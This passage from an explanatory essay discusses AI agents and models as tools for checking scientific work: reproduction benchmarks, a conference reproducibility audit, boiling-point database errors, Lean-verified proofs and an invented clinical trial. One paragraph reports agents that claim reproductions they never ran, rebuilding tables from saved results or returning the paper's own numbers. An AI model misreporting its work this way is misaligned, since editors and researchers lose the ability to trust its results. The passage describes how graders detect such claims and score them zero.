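The researchers had verified that the materials for the first group were available, but every agent still failed on most of those papers. Failed attempts stopped after using an average of only 29% of the computing budget. The agents' most common error was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In an older effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. The papers were different, but a skilled person could probably reproduce many results that these agents couldn't. The test didn't include the strongest models available in late 2026, which might also do better.

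Suppose 10 papers in 100 report a wrong result, and an agent reproduces 40 of the 90 correct results and none of the wrong ones. It fails on 60 papers, of which only 10 are wrong, so a failure raises the chance that a result is wrong from 10% to only about 17%. A success is much more informative, provided the agent really ran the experiment.

### Finding out why a result didn't match

Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, tried to separate these causes. They audited 133 tables and figures from 36 papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference. Each paper's authors first stated which results their code should reproduce and what might prevent it, such as private data or a very long running time. An AI agent then ran what it could, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise.

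The agent's checks were unsuccessful for 85 of the 133 results, but in 68 of those cases the audit found no reason to ask the authors for anything. Three of the 48 successful checks still called for a clarification or repair. The reviewers raised 20 issues and eventually closed all of them, although they could not confirm full reproduction in every case.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented paper that reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models. The agent runs the code and gets 0.64 and 0.36. These are the squares of the reported errors, so the seemingly serious discrepancy evidently comes from a final square root missing from the code. The code needs a correction, and the published numbers may be fine.

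Relying on authors' statements is risky because an author could use them to explain away a real problem. Dong and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which rewriting the explanations on a checklist made an AI assistant's assessments more favourable, although the papers hadn't changed.

Agents can also claim to have reproduced a result when they haven't. A script may rebuild a table from saved results without re-running the experiment, and some agents have returned the paper's numbers when they lacked the materials to calculate them. Salunkhe and colleagues score such answers zero. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) also disregards the agent's own verdict. A language model extracts the agent's result and checks how the agent obtained it, and an ordinary program compares the numbers. By this method, agents reproduced 76.6% of 1,695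 quantitative claims from 20 papers. The rate is higher than those in *RECLAIM* partly because it covers every claim, including minor ones, while *RECLAIM* counts only one central result per paper.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger effort, a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one claim that a paper was wrong, because the agent had compared running times in different units.

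An editor should therefore treat a mismatch as a question for the authors until somebody finds its cause. A specific error she can inspect, such as a wrong formula in the code, is much stronger evidence against a paper than a failed run.

### A disagreement over boiling points

According to Qazinform, Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, found errors in a widely used reference database while using an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules. The model's predictions consistently differed from the database, which dates back more than 75 years. He first assumed that the model was wrong, but then read the original papers and found that the errors were in the database. The model also led him to a typo in an older paper, and to inaccurate measurements that modern reference works had carried over from century-old studies.

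A model can spot a mistyped boiling point because it learns how boiling points depend on molecular structure, and the wrong value doesn't fit the pattern. The idea predates current AI systems. Qu, Kearsley and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Convolutional Neural Network Applied to the Prediction of Normal Boiling Point*, found that their model exposed errors in its training data.

*Predicting Aqueous Solubility of Organic Molecules Using Deep Learning Models* (2021) gives two examples of questionable solubility values in a database of about 17,000 molecules, too many to check by hand. One value that disagreed sharply with the models' predictions was for a breakdown product of the molecule, not the molecule itself. For another molecule, the literature contained two values that differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and the predictions were closer to the one the database hadn't used.

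Pios used the disagreement to decide where to look, but relied on the original papers to determine which value was correct. Some molecules really are unusual, and a model will wrongly flag their values. It will also miss small errors. Qu and colleagues' predictions were typically within 6 degrees, so a database value that was off by 3 degrees wouldn't stand out. If an error affected a whole family of molecules in the same way, the model might learn it as part of the pattern.

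### Formal proofs and OpenAI's manuscripts

Lean can settle whether a proof is valid. Someone first translates the theorem and its proof into Lean's formal language. A program then checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A reader who trusts this program doesn't have to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

The translated statement may not mean what the mathematician intended, however, and Lean can't detect this. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a formula that looks like ordinary subtraction may mean something else. A definition can also be impossible to satisfy. If a theorem is about networks with a certain property, and the formal definition accidentally excludes every network, any conclusion about such networks is trivially true and Lean will accept a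 proof of it. A specialist has to read the statement and its definitions to notice these errors, but this text is usually much shorter than the proof.

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts show how much work this kind of checking can save people. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most of the results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Referees couldn't work nearly that fast. People have to check the reasoning for the roughly 58% of main results without a Lean version, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of those proofs could contain errors. Lean would catch a mistake like the sign error behind the three withdrawals in a formal version of the proof.

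Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that a formal check doesn't establish whether a result is new or important. It also doesn't establish how the model found the proof. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results. His doubt concerns the model's abilities. A correct proof remains correct even if the model needed a hundred attempts or a lot of human help.

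Independent checking had barely begun in the first days after the release. Engadget describes the results as confirmed by OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account seems more likely, since experts often need months to review a single major proof. The three withdrawals and 14 revisions are evidence that scrutiny finds mistakes, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the other manuscripts have been read closely. OpenAI has promised to keep earlier versions public when it makes corrections, so outsiders will be able to count the manuscripts that change.

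### Re-running the invented trial

Re-running the published analysis would not expose the fault in the invented trial. An agent with the authors' code and data would get the published p-value, because the code removes the 8 dropouts before it calculates anything. The agent would correctly report a successful reproduction, and an editor might then trust the conclusion more than she should. Bianchi and colleagues' checker might also pass the paper, because its instructions exclude comments on experimental design choices and it could class the removal of dropouts as one.

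An agent could expose the problem by putting the 8 patients back and calculating the p-value for every possible number of relapses among them. The p-value would range from about 0.006 if none relapsed to 0.18 if all did. The calculation is quick, but somebody has to know it is worth asking for. If the investigators recorded what happened to the 8 patients, their data would show which result is right.

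Re-running is better suited to simpler faults. If the relapses were miscounted or the code for the statistical test contained a mistake, the new result might not match the published one. Data from invented patients would still reproduce the published result. Re-running also wouldn't turn up the larger trial that found no benefit, because it uses only the data from this one.
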